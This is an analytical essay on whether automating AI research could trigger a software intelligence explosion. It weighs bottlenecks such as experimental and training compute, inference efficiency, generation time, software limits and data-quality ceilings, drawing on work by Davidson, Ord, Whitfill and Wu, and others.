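Even a total above 1 might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the combined cost from $100 million to $55 million. Making it free saves only another $5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", which ends when the part that AI can't improve accounts for nearly all of the cost.

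### More researchers on the same chips

Compute for experiments is the most obvious candidate for the part of AI research that AI can't improve. A data centre could run a million AI researchers, but they would still need compute to test their ideas. How much this slows them depends on how well they can replace experiments with careful thought.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The higher it is, the more easily one input replaces the other. If experimental compute K and research labour L have equal weight, research output is

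Y = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With K fixed at 1 and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes 2L/(L + 1), which never exceeds 2. With σ at 2, it becomes (½ + ½√L)², and raising L from 1 to 100 gives 5.5² ≈ 30. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K · L).

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
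| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A low σ also makes the acceleration condition harder to meet over time. At the start, 1% more labour raises output by 0.5%. If σ is 0.5, by the time labour has grown ninefold, another 1% raises output by only 0.1%. In the invented case with a total of 1.04, the effect through the AI's ability would shrink from 0.64 to about 0.13. The total would fall to 0.53, and progress would slow.

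In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is below 1, only the direct effect of earlier discoveries matters in the end. An explosion would then require that effect alone to exceed 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could set one off too. They consider this fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek using data from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing and researchers replace each other easily, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. But the largest models also grew. If researchers need experiments nearly as big as those models, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than pay. On this assumption the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't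 allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data aren't enough to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company and year, and they assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which only 10% of the compute for research and development went to final training runs. That is nine times as much research compute as training compute, or 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. The level of the ratio doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's results, but any change in it over the decade would. Their work does establish that the answer depends on whether tests of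 new ideas have to grow along with the largest models.

### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Tom Davidson expects experimental compute to matter only late in a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives his reasons. He starts from what the formula implies about top speed. With equal weights and fixed compute, unlimited labour can multiply the pace of progress by at most

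2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The limit is 2 for σ = 0.5, 4 for σ = 0.67 and 32 for σ = 0.83. Estimates from other parts of the economy mostly imply limits between 2 and 100. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible because superintelligent researchers could choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early, whereas a washing-machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities.

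Davidson also doubts that the economic estimates of σ apply. They usually come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas in a software intelligence explosion it would change by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of σ over longer periods are closer to 1 because firms have time to adapt how they work to the inputs they have. Human firms take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AIs could do it in days or weeks.

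Davidson also argues that a fixed stock of chips doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that their number stays the same. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

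This is his best evidence, because it is about AI rather than factories. But the number of researchers and their total compute also rose enormously over those ten years, which could have hidden the effect. His argument about top speed relies on what seems plausible to him and the AI researchers he talked to. Davidson himself gave only a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

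### Improvements that need larger training runs

Training compute could hold back a self-improving AI even if experiments required no resources. If AI does all the research, and labour can replace experiments, acceleration depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. When r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, so the next doubling takes less time.

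Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. An older estimate for computer chess is only 0.83, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the whole debate rests on weaker data than most people realise.

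These estimates come from a period when training compute was growing, and the experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest that many of the gains depended on that growth. Forethought's September 2026 essay on data, also by Davidson, considers the case where progress would be half as fast if training compute were held constant. This would halve r, lowering its range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, so progress would slow down at every value in the new range. Davidson says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

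Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

ability = min(A, T) · T

With T fixed at 100, increasing A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Increasing A further, to a million, adds nothing, because the training runs are too small to benefit from the better algorithm.

They also offer a reason for hope, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have them. Had compute been fixed, they might have looked for methods that suit small ones. The competition to train a small GPT-2-style model gives this some support, since volunteers achieved a more than 20-fold gain at a fixed and very small scale. But they were aiming at one fixed loss, and many of their tricks wouldn't help a model that has to do more. Nobody has tested the idea directly by holding a strong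 research team to a fixed training budget for several years and seeing how far its models improve.

### Two ways for the feedback to fail

Inference compute limits how many AI systems can do research at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes how many research tasks AI can do from how much work it does on them with a given amount of inference compute. Both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

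Suppose every project needs ten equally long tasks, and AI can do nine. Even if AI does its nine instantly, people still have to do the tenth, so research can go at most ten times as fast. To speed it up more, AI has to take over part of the tenth task. But if AI learns all ten tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more tasks. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

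Tadepalli calculated a return for each kind of improvement, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, the inputs were a 2.51-fold yearly fall in the inference compute needed for a given result and a 2.36-fold yearly growth in research staff:

log 2.51 / log 2.36 ≈ 1.07

For the range of tasks, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. The resulting return for the range of tasks was 3.45. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

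The 49% depends on which ranges of inputs seemed plausible, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not a probability. It also leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, which could only make an explosion less likely. The high return for the range of tasks assumes that research tasks resemble METR's, most of which have answers that a program can check. Models have been poor at open-ended work such as designing useful tests, so the true return could be lower.

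The result about efficiency is more informative. Tadepalli sorted the simulations by how fast efficiency improved. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth and none of the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ tenfold. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how much inference compute their old and new models use for the same work.

### The time needed for each generation

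A feedback loop also takes time to go round. Toby Ord calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). In the usual equation,

Ȧ = k · A^E

E is the total effect, a + b × c. If E stays above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this happens only because the equation lets each improvement take effect at once. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large those amounts become.

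Ord uses an example from Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs would do the work of making faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, and so on. The times add up to four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

If no generation can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but every later one takes three months. Speed then grows 16-fold a year, and the growth rate no longer rises.

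Ord thinks real progress could follow a similar course, growing exponentially at a pace set by people, then accelerating, then growing exponentially at a faster pace set by machines, and eventually levelling off. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, take only seconds, but Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too. This fits the results of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose gains depended heavily on the model inside it.

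Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. With the same chips, cutting a 13-week run to one week cuts the training compute to a thirteenth. Training would then have to become 13 times as efficient to match the old model's ability, and any method that works best in large runs would lose some of its advantage. The time it takes to produce each new model and the compute available to train it are therefore partly the same bottleneck.

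Ord's analysis also weakens the case for treating 1 as a clear dividing line. The total effect may be above 1 today and fall later, or the reverse, so a measurement over a few months can't show how the process will end. The equation describes efficiency rather than intelligence, so even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at work whose answers can't be checked.

### How much room software has left

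A feedback loop on fixed hardware must stop when no more efficient software exists. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that training could become about 10^13 times as efficient. They begin by assuming that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Before GPT-6 came out, they projected that its training would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, matching the brain would save a factor of

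10^29 / 10^24 = 10^5

They then argue that the brain is far from the limit. People spend little of their time on focused study, they could learn from much better material, and brains had to evolve within biological constraints. Davidson estimates a further gain of 10^4 to 10^12, for a total of 10^9 to 10^17.

The larger part of this estimate is a guess about learners that nobody has seen. The comparison with the brain is better grounded but also uncertain. Another estimate of lifetime learning, from the essay that likened the brain to an old Atari console, ranged from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and using the top of that range shrinks the factor of 10^5 to 10^3. The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution's share of the training.

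Even so, a thousandfold gain on existing chips would be large. The same authors estimate that better chips could add a further factor of about 10^6 before conventional computing reaches a physical limit on energy use, and that building more chips could add another factor of 10^5 using solar energy on Earth. If the software estimate is roughly right, a self-improving AI would probably meet one of the other bottlenecks long before it ran out of better programs.

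### The human-quality ceiling

Most of these models leave data out or count better data as better software. In his essay on data, Davidson considers whether that is a safe simplification. He doesn't expect the quantity of data to fall short, because greater efficiency lets a system reach the same ability with less data as well as less compute, and researchers can use the same text in every experiment.

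That is true of the definition, but past gains came while training sets were growing. An AI would have to learn much more efficiently from a fixed amount of text, well beyond the roughly two- to fivefold gain that better methods have achieved so far, or produce good training data itself.

Davidson worries more about data quality. At present, developers can improve their data by removing bad web pages or by paying experts to show how they work. The "human-quality ceiling" is his term for the best data they can easily get from people and the things people have made. An undergraduate's solution to a research problem is below this ceiling, and a superintelligence's would be above it.

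Above the ceiling, the AI has no better examples to copy, so it has to make them, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the answer quickly. AlphaZero used search to do this for chess moves. The method takes compute, but it can work beyond human level because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Davidson therefore expects progress to slow when AI passes the ceiling, then accelerate again from a lower speed.

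Davidson adds that the effect could be small, because data in many areas has been nearing the ceiling for years and progress there may not have slowed. Data may also get steadily harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. In that case, the difficulty has already been slowing past progress, and it would ease somewhat once data passes the ceiling. He thinks a single slowdown is more likely, because copying from people and creating from nothing seem like different kinds of work.

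### The paradigm tax

Davidson is also concerned about what happens when AI makes its own knowledge out of date. When AI first matches people at AI research, he expects it to be faster and more numerous but worse at learning from a few examples. Its understanding of the transformer will come from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote.

If AI then invents something as important as the transformer, no such library will exist for it. A person could study the first paper and try the method out. A model that needs many varied examples might be worse at using the new method than the old one, and could fall back below human level at research. Davidson calls this drop in ability the "paradigm tax".

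AI models need more examples than people do to learn a new idea. An AI company could make up for this by having its models write a new library of training material, including worked examples and practice problems. It could also find training methods that need fewer examples, or get models to learn more within a single long task. All of this takes time and compute. Once AI learns new ideas as efficiently as people do, this disadvantage disappears. AI could then even have an advantage, because it could read everything about a new method and practise it in thousands of copies at once.

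A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter argued that AI may need to learn as efficiently as people before any acceleration can begin, because good judgement about which experiments to try also comes from experience, and the experience needed keeps changing in a fast-moving field. Davidson answers that people would still handle the parts of research with little data, and that AI could get through those parts alone by constant testing and long reasoning. That seems reasonable for finding faults in code, but less convincing for choosing a research direction, where a test may take months to show that the choice was wrong.

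### Does an equal handicap leave acceleration intact?

Davidson would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. He expects them to delay it rather than stop it, because both make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose AI would need 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If everything takes 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

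The arithmetic is right for a handicap that multiplies every step by the same number. In the equation Ȧ = k · A^E, it lowers k and leaves E alone, and only E determines whether progress accelerates. But a handicap can also add the same amount of time to every step. The table continues Davidson's example on the assumption that each step takes a quarter as long as the last, and compares the two:

| Step | No handicap | 50% longer | 2 months added |
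|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 1 month | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Third | 0.25 months | 0.38 months | 2.25 months |
| Fourth | 0.06 months | 0.09 months | 2.06 months |

If each step takes an extra two months, progress speeds up at first and then settles at about one step every two months. Writing synthetic textbooks mostly multiplies the time per step rather than adding a fixed amount, since faster AIs write faster. Waiting for a factory to test a new part, or for customers to respond, adds a fixed time that no processor can shorten, which has the same effect as Ord's minimum generation time.

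The handicap could also grow. The further AI gets above human level, the longer it may have to think to produce an example better than its usual work, and this uses compute that experiments also need. Davidson chose an example with very fast acceleration, so the handicap would have to grow more than fourfold with each step to stop it. In the case with a total effect of 1.04, each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by just 3% per doubling would be enough to stop the acceleration.

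The estimates of r also count better training data as part of software progress, and some of that data came from a human supply that AI can use up only once. If half of past progress came from this supply and nothing replaced it, r would be halved, just as Davidson halves it for improvements that depend on scale. Most current estimates would then fall below 1, which would be worse than a delay. If AI can keep improving its data above the ceiling and doing so just takes more resources, r stays the same and Davidson's conclusion holds. Proof checkers and software tests make this likely for mathematics and much of programming, but it is an assumption for the rest of AI research.

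### Reed's case for years of delay

Tom Reed expects the delays to be longer because he thinks much of the necessary data doesn't exist in any form. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He believes most other jobs are now where programming would be without the internet.

Transformer reports that Reed thinks AI research also depends on tacit skill, as chipmaking does at TSMC. Examples include running a data centre the size of a small city and coordinating dozens of research projects. Reed expects the small delays in recording such skills and learning to train on the recordings to add up to several years. He also thinks automated researchers will be worst at inventing a new paradigm.

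His argument is weaker for AI research than for work outside AI companies, because the companies do that research themselves. They can record their own staff, run their own tests and see within days whether a change to the training code helped. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad ability to do other useful work. Suppose the total effect for algorithms is 1.04, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes broad ability respond 0.1% less strongly to the next gain. The total for broad ability is then 1.04 − 0.1 = 0.94. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while growth in broad ability slowed.

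Whether the delay lasts months or years depends mainly on how many rounds of outside data an AI needs one after another. Ten six-month rounds would take at least five years in sequence, even with unlimited processors, but could take six months if the AI could collect all the data at once. Reed's example of preparing for a board game suggests that the rounds can't all run at the same time, because a player often learns what to practise next only by losing.
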